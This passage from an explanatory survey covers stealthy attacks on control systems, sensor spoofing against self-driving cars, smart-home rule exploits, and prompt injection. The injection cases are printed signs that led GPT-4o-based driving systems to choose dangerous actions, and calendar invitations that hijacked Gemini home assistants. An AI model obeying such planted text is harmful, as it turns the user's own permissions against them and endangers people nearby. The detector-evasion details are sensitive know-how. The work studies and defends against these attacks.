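in a linear system. The attacker subtracts $Ga$, and the controller receives $Gu$, the reading it would expect. In the water tank, a pump might add 0.02 metres of water a minute while the attacker takes 0.02 metres a minute off the reading. The cumulative test that caught the drifting gauge would find nothing, because the residual does not change.

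Such an attack requires control of both commands and readings, and an accurate model of the plant. If the model is wrong by 10%, a tenth of the added water shows up in the reading, or 0.12 metres after an hour.

| Attack | What the attacker has to know | What the attacker has to alter | What may reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant or slowly growing bias | Roughly how much change the alarms tolerate | One reading | A second sensor or the plant's energy use |
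| False data injection with $a = Hc$ | How every affected sensor relates to the system | All the affected readings | One true reading among them |
| Replay | When the process is steady | The readings, plus some means of doing harm | A change in commands or surroundings |
| Covert | An accurate model of the plant | Commands and readings | Errors in the model, or a sensor outside the attacker's control |

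*Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) describes replay and covert attacks in the same mathematical terms, regardless of the detector used. It also covers zero-dynamics attacks, which exploit motions inside a system that cancel out before they reach its sensors. Whether such an attack can stay hidden depends on the physical system being controlled and on which signals the defender receives. If the commands and readings contain no discrepancy, a more sophisticated algorithm cannot find one in them, so the defender needs another source of information.

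### How much damage a stealthy attack can do

A detector's success rate is no use for measuring attacks it never detects, so Urbina and colleagues measured how far an attacker could push a process in a given time without setting off the alarm. They compared that with the average time between false alarms. They assumed the attacker knew the detector's model, test and threshold, and adapted to every change in them.

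Researchers tested a false-sensor attack on a room-sized water treatment plant built for experiments. In one tank, the controller closed the inlet when the reading reached 0.8 metres, and the water overflowed at 1.1 metres. The attacker made the reported level rise more slowly than the real one, so the tank would overflow if the reading fell 0.3 metres behind before the inlet closed. A test that checked each reading separately could prevent this only with a threshold so low that false alarms became frequent. A test that added up deviations over time prevented it with one false alarm every 170 minutes on average. That average is rough because it comes from only eight hours of normal operation, or about three false alarms.

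Another part of the plant added acid to the water to keep its pH near 7. A pH below 5 would damage filters, pipes and sensors. With the best detection model tested, a hidden attack needed more than five minutes to push the pH that low, compared with less than three minutes with a simpler linear model. The attack would eventually succeed with any of the models. Better detection delayed the drop in pH, which helps only if someone or something intervenes in time.

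Hiding a false command proved harder than hiding a false reading. An attacker who controls a sensor chooses exactly what the detector receives, but one who controls only a generator has to guess how the grid will respond. Changes in demand, such as customers switching on kettles, can make that guess wrong.

Whether the damage has a limit depends partly on the physics of the process. One of the results that ud din and colleagues prove concerns an attack that shifts the residual by a small, constant amount. In its simplest form, the hidden error $\varepsilon$, the gap between the real and the estimated condition, follows

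$$\varepsilon_{k+1} = \lambda\,(\varepsilon_k + d)$$

where $d$ is the small push that the attack adds at each step. The number $\lambda$ describes what the process does with an error if left alone. Suppose $d$ is 0.1 and the attack lasts 60 steps.

- If $\lambda$ is 0.9, the process loses a tenth of any error at each step, as a warm room loses heat to the cold air outside. The hidden error levels off at 0.9.
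- If $\lambda$ is 1, the process keeps whatever error it has. Water stays in a tank, and a car that has moved sideways does not slide back by itself. The hidden error reaches 6 and goes on growing.
- If $\lambda$ is 1.1, errors feed on themselves, as they do in a self-balancing scooter without its controller. The hidden error passes 300.

The shift in the residual is equally small in all three cases. This explains why the same detector might protect a heated room quite well and a tank or a car badly. The result applies to linear systems, but a real process will eventually hit a physical limit, such as the rim of the tank.

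Engineers can also use the detector to work out the worst case in advance. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses the detector to define the set of false readings that would stay hidden, and requires the controller to withstand all of them. The method assumes the controller sits beside the actuator, where an attacker cannot reach the commands.

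Any such limit applies only to quantities that the model includes. In *Dual State-space Fidelity Blade (D-STAB)*, Shen, Tu and colleagues (2025) simulated a battery charger whose monitor used a common simplified model. Altered charger settings made lithium build up unevenly inside the battery's particles, which can damage a battery over time, while the voltage, current and overall charge stayed within their normal ranges. The simplified model had no term for the uneven build-up, so the monitor could not check for it. The attacker in this study needed a more detailed model of the battery than the defender had.

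### Attacks that need no model of the plant

Research from 2026 shows that attackers can sometimes use recordings of normal operation instead of a detailed model to carry out a stealthy attack. This weakens the argument that such attacks are a largely theoretical danger, which for years rested mainly on the need for a model.

In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, ud din and Ahmed (2026) simulated a small electric vehicle changing lanes at 20 kilometres an hour. The attacker could read the vehicle's internal network and alter one signal, the measured position in the lane. The vehicle strayed 1.25 metres from its intended path, more than the 0.9 metres between the centre and edge of the lane, and stayed outside the lane for 9.2 seconds. Seven monitors, each set to give a false alarm on 1% of normal samples, raised alarms on less than 2.4%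 of samples during the attack. Cruder attacks set them off 66 to 100% of the time.

The attack did about as much harm as a version that had the full model, and was about as well hidden. Under the car industry's standard method for rating threats, the attack's feasibility rating rose from "low" to "high" because the attacker no longer needed confidential design data. But none of the seven monitors was a CUSUM test, the kind of test that did best in the water plant.

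The other 2026 study, by ud din and colleagues, used the same simulated vehicle and a different method. The vehicle strayed 2.51 metres and spent 3.4 seconds outside its lane. Two detectors that monitored only the falsified signal flagged 0.1% of the attacked samples, while three detectors that compared several signals flagged between 23% and 28%.

The paper counts all five detectors as evaded, which overstates the attack's success. Software that counts alarms could easily notice when a detector that normally flags one sample in a hundred suddenly flags one in four. But two of the three detectors had already trained on labelled examples of this attack, so they might do worse against an unfamiliar one. The researchers also tested the attack in real time on truck hardware connected to a simulation, where it produced a speed error of about 8 kilometres an hour and stayed below the detection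 threshold.

Both studies come from the same group at Ohio State University. They show that an attacker can stay hidden without a model of the vehicle, but only in one simulated vehicle and under driving conditions similar to those in the recordings. Recordings of gentle summer driving would be less useful to an attacker during an emergency stop on ice.

*Iterative Behavioral Identification for Covert Misappropriation Attacks* (2026) extends the idea to covert attacks. The intruder starts with no knowledge of the plant or its controller, but can read and alter both commands and readings, and learns to predict the plant's behavior from the intercepted data. The data must be varied enough, because an intruder can learn little about how a tank would respond to a sudden burst of heat if it has stayed at 70 degrees for a month.

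In all this work, the attacker's main obstacle is still getting into the network and staying there unnoticed long enough to record it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

*A Survey of Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abshari and Sridhar, 2025) notes that anomalies in these systems can be either attacks or faults. A controller responds to a false reading the same way whether an attack or a fault caused it. Two airliner crashes that together killed 346 people each began with a faulty sensor and involved no attacker.

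The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a program called MCAS to compensate. MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, appeared too steep. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time.

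On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Mechanics had installed it the day before, and Indonesian investigators concluded that a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. The flight-control program MCAS received the false angle and pushed the nose down for up to ten seconds at a time. Whenever the pilots corrected with their trim switches, the program waited five seconds and started again. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

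In the hot-water tank, the controller stopped once it had brought the false reading to the setpoint. MCAS never reached such a point because the reading remained about 21 degrees too high even as lowering the nose reduced the true angle, so the program kept acting. Each new command moved the tail from wherever the last one had left it, and the pilots had to cancel each command in full to stay level.

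The aircraft had the information needed to detect the fault. The right-hand sensor was working, and the residual, the difference between the two sensors' readings, would have been about 21 degrees. Boeing had designed a warning for such a disagreement, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not bought.

The same aircraft had developed the same fault the previous evening. That crew turned off the motor that moved the tail, adjusted the tail by hand and landed safely. On 10 March 2019, the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also turned off the motor after a sensor failed just after take-off. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the hand wheel too hard to turn. They turned the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. Ethiopian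 investigators blamed an electrical fault for the sensor's failure, while American and French investigators thought a bird had probably struck it.

Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and switches MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, because a disagreement that large shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. MCAS now also acts only once each time the angle appears too high, and can no longer overpower the pilots' controls. The US Federal Aviation Administration let the aircraft fly again in November 2020.

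### Trust in displays, too many alarms and lost skills

The pilots of the 737 MAX received many warnings, but none identified the cause. The false angle-of-attack reading also corrupted the calculated airspeed and altitude, so the control column shook to warn of a stall that wasn't happening, and messages reported that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. In 2019 the NTSB found that Boeing had tested how pilots would respond to unwanted MCAS commands, but had not simulated the sensor failure behind them or the other alerts it would trigger. Boeing's safety assessment therefore assumed that pilots would react correctly, without accounting for the effect of those alerts.

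Operators in industrial control rooms can receive more alarms than they can investigate. Before an explosion at an oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, or one every two or three seconds, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Automatic attack detection can add false alarms. One every 170 minutes may be tolerable for a single tank, but a plant with 100 such detectors would have one every 1.7 minutes. Staff may respond by raising the alarm thresholds, which lets a slow attack go further without triggering an alarm.

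When no alarm sounds, people tend to believe the display. In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston when its GPS antenna cable came loose. The receiver began to estimate the ship's position from its speed and heading, without allowing for wind or current, and marked the change with a few small letters on its screen. The autopilot followed the estimate for about 34 hours, until the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was.

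The officers had other evidence that the ship was off course. Lookouts reported lights and breaking water that did not fit the planned route, and the ship did not pass a buoy it should have passed. The officer on watch told the captain that he had seen the buoy. He later told the NTSB that he had not seen it, but had reported it because the GPS showed the ship on course.

Somebody who notices the deception may have to take over by hand, and automation gives people less practice at that. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators of an automated process have little to do until something unusual happens, and then need more skill than routine work required. Some American utilities had to run their waterworks by hand after the July 2026 attacks, which is possible only where somebody still knows how.

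Some skills fade more than others. In a 2014 study, the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, gradually removing the automation. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, even those who seldom practised. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

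## How a false reading becomes a wrong manoeuvre in a self-driving vehicle

Unlike a thermostat, which turns one reading into one command, a self-driving car builds a picture of the road from several kinds of sensor, predicts what other road users will do and chooses a path, many times a second. A false reading has to get through all of that software before it can affect the brakes or the steering, and some of it is designed to discard readings that make no sense.

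### From sensors to brakes

Suppose a car is following a van along a city street. Its cameras record images, its radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and its lidar measures distance with laser pulses. Detection software finds the van, draws a box around it and labels it. Localisation software works out where the car is, often to within a few centimetres, by combining data from satellite navigation and motion sensors and matching the lidar data to a detailed map.

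Tracking software links the van's box in one frame, or set of readings, with its box in the next, so the car records a single moving van. Prediction software projects that movement a few seconds ahead. Planning software then chooses a manoeuvre, such as slowing down, and control software turns it into commands for the brakes, throttle and steering.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers to see which attacks could pass through this whole pipeline. They drew each attack as an error propagation graph, which runs from physical interference through software errors to a consequence such as a collision. Each step has a condition, for example that the camera's data counts for more than the other sensors' data. An attack can cause harm only if every condition holds along at least one path.

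The graphs show whether a path exists, but not how likely an attack is to succeed. Fifteen specialists each checked the graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated them correct or largely correct on every aspect of accuracy, but only 53% approved of how the graphs handled uncertainty.

### A phantom vehicle in the lidar data

A lidar sends out a laser pulse and times the echo. The distance to the object is

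$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ is the time the pulse takes to go out and back. The echo from a van 10 metres ahead arrives after about 67 nanoseconds. If a false pulse arrives earlier, the lidar records something closer than the van.

Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that uses false pulses to create a phantom vehicle and make the car brake. The simplest version puts the phantom right in front of the car. Faking an object less than 5 metres away is still hard against modern lidars and good detection software, because a real vehicle that close fills much of the lidar's view with closely spaced points, and an attacker can add only a limited number of points within a narrow angle.

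A phantom at medium range is easier to create, but the car has no immediate reason to brake hard for it. The prediction software can supply that reason. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second and a phantom appears 40 metres ahead. From frame to frame, the attacker shifts the false points so that the phantom seems to be moving at only 5 metres per second. If the prediction software looks three seconds ahead, it expects a gap of

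$$40 - (15 - 5) \times 3 = 10 \text{ metres}$$

The planning software may then brake hard, although nothing false ever appeared close to the car.

Whether a false reading leads to a wrong manoeuvre depends on three properties of the error, which Zhang and colleagues call precision, continuity and distance. Precision is how closely the error matches what the attacker intended. If a phantom object jumps about at random, it has no steady speed from which the software can predict its future position.

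Continuity is how reliably the error lasts from one frame to the next. A phantom that appears in a single frame looks like noise, but one that appears in most frames can become a track, because tracking software tolerates short gaps. This tolerance also makes a real object harder to hide. If an object disappears for one frame, the software keeps tracking it, so the attacker has to hide it in almost every frame.

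Distance means how far the false object appears to be from the car, not how far away the attacker is. A close object requires an immediate response, one at medium range may matter soon, and a distant one does not directly affect the car.

Zhang and colleagues consider the medium-range attack achievable with existing techniques, but they base this on analysis, not a vehicle test. The attack would also have to work despite the car's cameras, which would show an empty road.

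### When one sensor outweighs the others

Cameras, lidar, radar and motion sensors have different weaknesses, which is a good reason to put all of them on the same car.

| Sensor | What can deceive it | What the car may get wrong | What limits the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Altered signs, projected images, strong or infrared light, sound that disturbs the image stabiliser | Missing, mislabelled or phantom objects; wrong lanes or distances | The view changes with distance, angle and lighting |
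| Lidar | False laser pulses, mirrors, specially shaped objects | Phantom or missing objects; the car's own position | Nearby objects need many points; newer lidars vary their pulses |
| Radar | False radio echoes, reflective materials | Phantom or missing objects; wrong distance, speed or direction | The signal weakens with distance, and hiding an object takes a strong one |
| Motion sensors | Sound or radio interference | The car's own movement | The source must be close and well aligned |

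Whether sensor fusion suppresses a false reading depends on how the software combines the sensors. For the car's position, a common method gives more weight to the sensor that is normally more accurate. If the typical error is $\sigma_G$ for satellite navigation and $\sigma_L$ for lidar, a false shift $\Delta$ in the satellite position moves the combined estimate by

$$\frac{\sigma_L^2}{\sigma_L^2 + \sigma_G^2}\,\Delta$$

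If the typical errors are 1 metre for satellite navigation and 0.1 metres for lidar, a false shift of 10 metres in the satellite reading moves the car's estimated position by only 10 centimetres. But on a long road with few landmarks, the lidar's typical error might rise to 1 metre. The same false shift would then move the estimate by 5 metres, more than the width of a lane. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which an attack took the car off the road by exploiting moments when satellite navigation could override more reliable sensors.

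When only one of a car's sensors detects an object, the software needs a rule for whether to treat it as real. If it accepts anything that either the camera or the lidar detects, an attacker has to fool both to hide an object, but a phantom in one is enough to make the car brake. If it requires both to detect the object, phantoms are harder to create, but hiding a real object from one sensor is enough to make the software ignore it. Real systems use more complicated rules, but they face the same trade-off.

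Some attacks are designed to get past sensor fusion. One group made a physical object that neither the camera software nor the lidar software detected. Another group changed only the lidar data, placing false points in line with a real object in the camera image. The camera and lidar data then matched on the object's direction, but the lidar gave the wrong distance.

Researchers have not tested sensor fusion enough to show how much protection it gives. Zhang and colleagues found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been tested on a system that used it. Of the 48 studies examined in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), 16 proposed fusion as a defence, often without testing it against the attack it was meant to stop. Khan and colleagues also simulated a combined attack on cameras and lidar that produced a phantom object, but did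 not try it on a real vehicle.

### Why laboratory attacks may fail on the road

An attack that fools one piece of software may have no effect on a complete car. Researchers have deceived a prediction network used in Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, but Apollo relies on that network only when another vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Apollo also smooths out movements before predicting them, and it may make no prediction for something that is barely moving. One published attack makes a parked car seem about to pull out, but Apollo would not predict a parked car's path, according to Zhang and colleagues.

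Attackers rarely know exactly which sensors and software a car uses, and weather and lighting change how a prepared object looks. Sustaining an error is also harder than causing it once. In one study of attacks on prediction software, misleading the software for six frames was much harder than misleading it for one.

Even a lasting error may do no harm. Misreading a stop sign could cause a crash if another vehicle is crossing, but not if the junction is empty. Prediction errors and delays in detecting objects also cause crashes only in particular traffic situations.

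In some cases, though, the later stages make a small error worse. Zhang and colleagues showed this with recorded driving data. When they changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second, the tracking software dropped the car and started a new track, which was too short for the prediction software to use. In another test, they delayed the lidar data by one second, and the fused system missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. In a third, an error of less than a metre in the self-driving car's own position made the software predict that another vehicle would accelerate towards it. No vehicle acted on these errors, so the tests do not show whether the planning software would have corrected them.

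### Altered signs and production cars

A few stickers can make image-recognition software misread a road sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that a commercial car consistently misread altered signs in real driving conditions.

Attacks were much less successful in a broader test. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from four production car models sold by leading brands in the United States. Of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack method, 28 had no effect. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that had introduced the attacks. But some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, so individual models can still be vulnerable despite the low average.

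Part of the explanation is that these cars remember signs. Once a car has recognised a stop sign, it keeps the sign and its location in memory until it has passed it. Hiding the sign therefore has to work every time the car could recognise it, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. If the car has $n$ chances to read a sign and the attack succeeds each time with probability $p$, independently of the other times, then

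$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^n, \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If an attack has a 50% chance of success on each of five attempts, hiding a sign works about 3% of the time, because all five attempts must succeed, while a fake sign works about 97% of the time, because only one must. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the production cars, so their 6.67% figure does not apply to fake signs.

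### Hiding a pedestrian from lidar

Most early lidar attacks took place in laboratories or against vehicles moving at walking pace. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested an attack on a private road against a car travelling at up to 60 kilometres an hour. They tried to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane by using a roadside laser that tracked the car's lidar from as far as 110 metres away.

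The attack hid the pedestrian from one recent lidar at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. That is roughly the braking distance at 60 kilometres an hour, not counting reaction time. A car travelling at that speed would probably not stop in time if it detected the pedestrian only then.

The researchers also attacked a lidar that uses pulse fingerprinting, a form of active probing based on the intervals between pulses. At 60 kilometres an hour, the attack hid the pedestrian every time at distances over 40 metres, but only 50% of the time between 20 and 30 metres. The 50% figure is not evidence that the attack worked at close range, because the system missed the pedestrian 51% of the time at that distance without any attack.

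The researchers attacked a self-driving vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without interference, it stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. During the attack, it failed to detect the car and hit it at about 5 kilometres an hour, a speed chosen for safety. In another test, the vehicle was travelling at up to 15 kilometres an hour when it stopped for a phantom wall, and it stayed there until the attack ended.

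These tests show that false lidar data can control a real vehicle's movements, but the vehicle detected obstacles with lidar alone. A camera might have revealed the inflatable car or shown that there was no wall. The lidar also scanned in a predictable pattern, whereas many newer models randomise the timing of their pulses. This prevents attackers from placing phantom objects in the same way, so the medium-range phantom is less of a threat to those models.

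Randomised timing does not prevent attacks that hide objects by flooding the lidar with pulses. Fingerprinting makes these attacks harder, but a more complex fingerprint needs more pulses. The extra pulses would either require more laser power, which could harm people's eyes, or leave less power for detecting distant objects.

Checking pulses may not help against a mirror, because it reflects the lidar's own light. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes experiments in which ordinary flat mirrors created phantom obstacles or hid real ones, and caused Autoware to make hazardous driving decisions.

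False laser pulses can also mislead a car about its own position. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres in experiments with real ground vehicles and three common localisation methods. Such attacks often failed in city streets and indoors, where the lidar can compare many features with its map. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that changes the false points over time and works better in those places. The researchers also developed a defence that compares the lidar's estimate of movement with one from the vehicle's motion sensors, which the laser does not affect.

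### Driving with a single network

Zhang and colleagues left out end-to-end driving, in which one neural network turns sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking commands. Developers are increasingly interested in this approach, and some rely on cameras alone. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, cite Tesla, which deliberately omits lidar and radar. A camera-only car has no other kind of sensor to check a false image of an obstacle against.

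An end-to-end network may still use several kinds of sensor, but the others will not necessarily compensate for false data from one. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two such networks in a driving simulator. They altered only the camera images, simulating blur caused by sound, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, and small digital changes that made nonexistent objects appear in the images.

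They scored each drive by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each offence. A car that finished the route but hit one pedestrian and ran one red light would score

$$100 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 35$$

In the worst case, the attacks reduced the driving score by 99%, and even intermittent attacks could cause serious failures. These results suggest that the networks had learned to depend heavily on their cameras, so accurate data from other sensors could not make up for the false images. But the tests used a single route of 1,130 metres in a simulated town, and the digital attack would require access to the images inside the car.

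Errors are also harder to trace in a network that has no separate detection or prediction stage to inspect. Sahu and colleagues therefore built a detector that works outside the network and checks for inconsistencies between overlapping camera views and between successive frames. They trained it on examples of the same three attacks, so it may perform worse against an unfamiliar one.

End-to-end networks can fail without any false data. In *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), two of them drove noticeably worse when the simulated vehicles around them behaved aggressively.

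### Vehicles that obey text

Some experimental vehicles use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in words. The model may recognise a situation that its developers never planned for. But it can also read any text in front of the camera, which makes it vulnerable to prompt injection from a printed sign.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether signs could make a driving system choose a dangerous action. They digitally added the signs to images given to DriveLM, a research system that asks a model questions about images from six cameras before choosing an action. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the system chose the attacker's action in 82% of the images, compared with 6% without a sign. With InternVL, an open-weight model, adding a sign raised the rate from 29% to 55%.

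Researchers printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robot car whose path was blocked by another robot. GPT-4o wrongly ordered the car forward in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the other robot, and 93% with a sign nearby. For InternVL, the rate rose from 17% without a sign to 54% with one on the other robot and 42% with one nearby.

In one example, GPT-4o recognised that the robots could collide but decided to go ahead because it took the sign's false information as evidence that this was safe.

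In two early attempts, DriveLM detected pedestrians crossing and correctly stopped despite a sign telling it to go. One of these signs worked after the researchers changed its colours but not its wording. They searched for effective signs by testing many versions on the same model, and they knew the instructions its operator had given it. An attacker without that access would probably do worse.

The tests measured whether the model gave a dangerous command, not whether a full-sized car with an independent emergency brake would crash. GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026, and newer ones may be better at ignoring such signs. But a model that reads text better could also be more vulnerable. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability on unfamiliar images to its being better at recognising text.

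A self-driving vehicle has to decide which signs it must obey. It cannot ignore all text, because drivers have to follow stop signs and temporary notices at roadworks.

### The 2015 Jeep demonstration

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over parts of a Jeep Cherokee by sending it commands, without falsifying its sensor data. Andy Greenberg, a *Wired* journalist who had agreed to the test, was driving. The researchers, in a house about 10 miles away, reached the Jeep's entertainment system through its mobile data connection. They could then use that system to send commands over the internal network that linked the car's control units.

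They turned on the wipers and the radio, then disabled the transmission on a motorway, so the accelerator stopped working and the Jeep slowed to a crawl. Later, at low speed, they disabled the brakes and the Jeep rolled into a ditch. At that time they could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse. In 2016 they showed that they could interfere with the steering at higher speeds, but this time their laptop was plugged into the car.

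The Jeep's control units acted on forged messages, even though the car was not self-driving. Within days of Greenberg's article, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to update their software, and the mobile network Sprint blocked the connection the researchers had used.

### Security rules for vehicles

After the Jeep recall, regulators began to treat vehicle security as a condition of sale. The main international rule is UN Regulation 155, which governments adopted in 2020. It requires manufacturers to assess the risk of attacks, protect each vehicle type against them, and keep watching for new attacks after the vehicles are on the road. They must consider threats such as forged messages and false satellite signals. A companion rule, Regulation 156, covers software updates.

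The European Union applied Regulation 155 to new vehicle types in July 2022 and to all new vehicles in July 2024. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan there because the car's older electronics did not comply. China's own mandatory standard began to apply to new vehicle types in January 2026.

The United States has no equivalent general requirement. Its road safety agency, NHTSA, publishes voluntary security guidance and can order a recall if a weakness amounts to a safety defect. A separate rule from January 2025 restricts connected-car technology linked to China or Russia, starting with software in the 2027 model year, but it does not address how well the technology withstands an attack.

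Regulation 155 mostly covers how manufacturers manage risk. It does not require a lidar to pass a test in which someone aims a laser at it, or specify how a car should respond when its camera and radar readings conflict. A manufacturer could therefore comply and still sell a car that is vulnerable to some of the attacks described here.

### Attacks outside tests

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case, outside tests, of someone deceiving a road vehicle's sensors to make it steer or brake dangerously. The false satellite signals in Kyiv disrupted car navigation, but they were meant to mislead drones and missiles. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters stopped robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, but the cones were real, so the sensors were not deceived.

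Criminals, however, have used altered commands. In thefts cited by ud din and colleagues, thieves injected forged messages into a car's internal network, exploiting the same general weakness that Miller and Valasek did.

A sensor attack could be difficult to recognise. In 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation after 354 complaints that Teslas had braked unexpectedly, often with no obstacle in sight. If someone created a phantom obstacle with a laser, the car's records might show only that it had detected something and braked. Without the raw sensor data, investigators could easily mistake the attack for an ordinary fault.

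## Connected homes and the AI assistants that run them

A car's manufacturer decides how its sensors affect its brakes, but the residents of a connected home often make such decisions themselves, by writing rules that link devices from several manufacturers. For example, a rule can unlock a door when a smoke alarm sounds, even if neither device's manufacturer planned for the two to work together.

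### Rules that set off other rules

A typical home automation rule has a trigger, a condition and an action (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, *SHACR*, 2026). The trigger is an event, such as a sensor detecting movement. The condition limits when the rule applies, for example only in the daytime. The action is a command, such as unlocking a door. A hub in the home or a cloud service waits for the trigger, checks the condition and sends the command.

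One rule's action can be another rule's trigger:

$$T_1 \wedge C_1 \Rightarrow A_1, \qquad A_1 \rightarrow T_2, \qquad T_2 \wedge C_2 \Rightarrow A_2$$

Here $T$, $C$ and $A$ are the trigger, condition and action of each rule, and $\wedge$ means "and". *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018) calls the combination a covert rule, because nobody wrote it. In its example, a resident turns on the television remotely so that a live show is ready when they get home. A second rule opens a window whenever the television comes on, so the window opens while the house is still empty.

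The link between two rules can also be physical. Marghalani and colleagues describe a flat with three sensible rules. The first runs a robot vacuum every day, the second records that somebody is present when the hallway sensor detects movement, and the third unlocks the front door in the daytime when somebody is present. If the vacuum passes the sensor during the day while the flat is empty, the system records that somebody is present and unlocks the door. Reading the rules would not reveal the problem, because the vacuum's effect on the motion sensor is not written in any of them.

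Homes can contain many such links. *SAFECHAIN* (2019) cites a real home with 85 devices and nearly 70 rules. Among 70 rules there are

$$70 \times 69 = 4{,}830$$

ways for one rule to trigger another, before counting longer chains. Most of these links will not exist, but a resident is unlikely to check them all.

Software can do some of the checking. Marghalani and colleagues gave a language model a map of where each device was and what physical effects it had, then tested how well it found conflicts in 203 rules from 70 apartments. They used the same kind of combined score as in the drone-spoofing tests, where 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.59 without the map, 0.79 with it, and 0.95 after the researchers added worked examples. But the apartments averaged only about three rules each, so the results are little evidence of how the model would do in a home with 70 rules. The test also didn't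 measure how common dangerous conflicts are.

### A false smoke alarm that unlocks a door

Suppose a resident writes a rule that unlocks the front door when the smoke alarm detects smoke, so that firefighters can get in. The hub then receives a smoke event, although there is no fire. Because the event matches the trigger and the rule has no conditions to check, the hub sends an unlock command. The lock confirms that the command came from the hub and unlocks the door.

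Only the first message was false. Encrypting the link between the hub and the lock would not help, because the hub did send the command. The lock's records would show an authorised unlocking.

An attacker may be able to unlock a home's door by faking a smoke alarm's signal, without touching the alarm itself. *Logic Bugs in IoT Platforms and Systems* (2019) reports that Zhou and colleagues found a way to connect a phantom device to a cloud service using the identity of a real smoke alarm. The service accepted the phantom's alarms and would unlock the door in response. *RESTRAIN* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a false temperature reading of 120°F (49°C) unlocks a door and opens a window.

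The resident could add a condition that somebody must be at home. An attacker would then have to fake both the smoke and someone's presence, which is harder but still possible, as the vacuum shows. The condition would also keep firefighters out of an empty house that was really burning.

The best-known early experiment on false home events appears in *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, 2016), which examined SmartThings, Samsung's home automation platform. Apps on the platform could announce events that appeared to come from a device, and other apps could not check the source. The researchers wrote an app with no permission to control anything and had it report carbon monoxide. A genuine alarm app received the report and sounded the siren. In another test, a false event stopped an app that switched lights on and off to make an empty house look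 occupied.

The researchers also analysed 499 SmartThings apps and found that 55% had access to more device functions than they used, often because the platform granted permissions in large bundles. They then asked 22 SmartThings users about an imaginary app that monitored batteries. Twenty wanted it to monitor their door lock, but only three realised that it could then send their door codes to a stranger. Most people in this small group were enthusiasts, so ordinary users may be no better informed.

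These results describe SmartThings as it was a decade ago, but *A Study of Data Store-based Home Automation* (2018) found a related weakness in Google's Nest platform. Nest's permissions largely prevented a simple device, such as a switch, from changing a security camera's settings directly. But an automation could let the switch change a shared setting that the camera also relied on. Permissions for each device are therefore not enough if automations can carry an effect from one device to another.

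*TAPFixer* (2024) sorts such interactions into eight patterns and traces unsafe rules to users' mistakes and misleading apps as well as to spoofed devices.

### How an assistant differs from a rule

If a connected home runs on fixed rules, a patient resident could list every event that can unlock the door. No one can make such a list for a language-model assistant, because almost any text it reads may affect what it does. In a prompt injection attack, a stranger may put instructions in an email, and the assistant carries them out with the resident's permissions.

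Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it has real authority that someone else tricks it into using. As with the false smoke event, the window or boiler receives a genuine command.

### Calendar invitations that opened windows

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated an attack on Google's Gemini assistants by planting instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. They used their own accounts and a real apartment. The attacker needed only the target's email address and an ordinary computer, although some users' calendar settings would have blocked a stranger's invitation.

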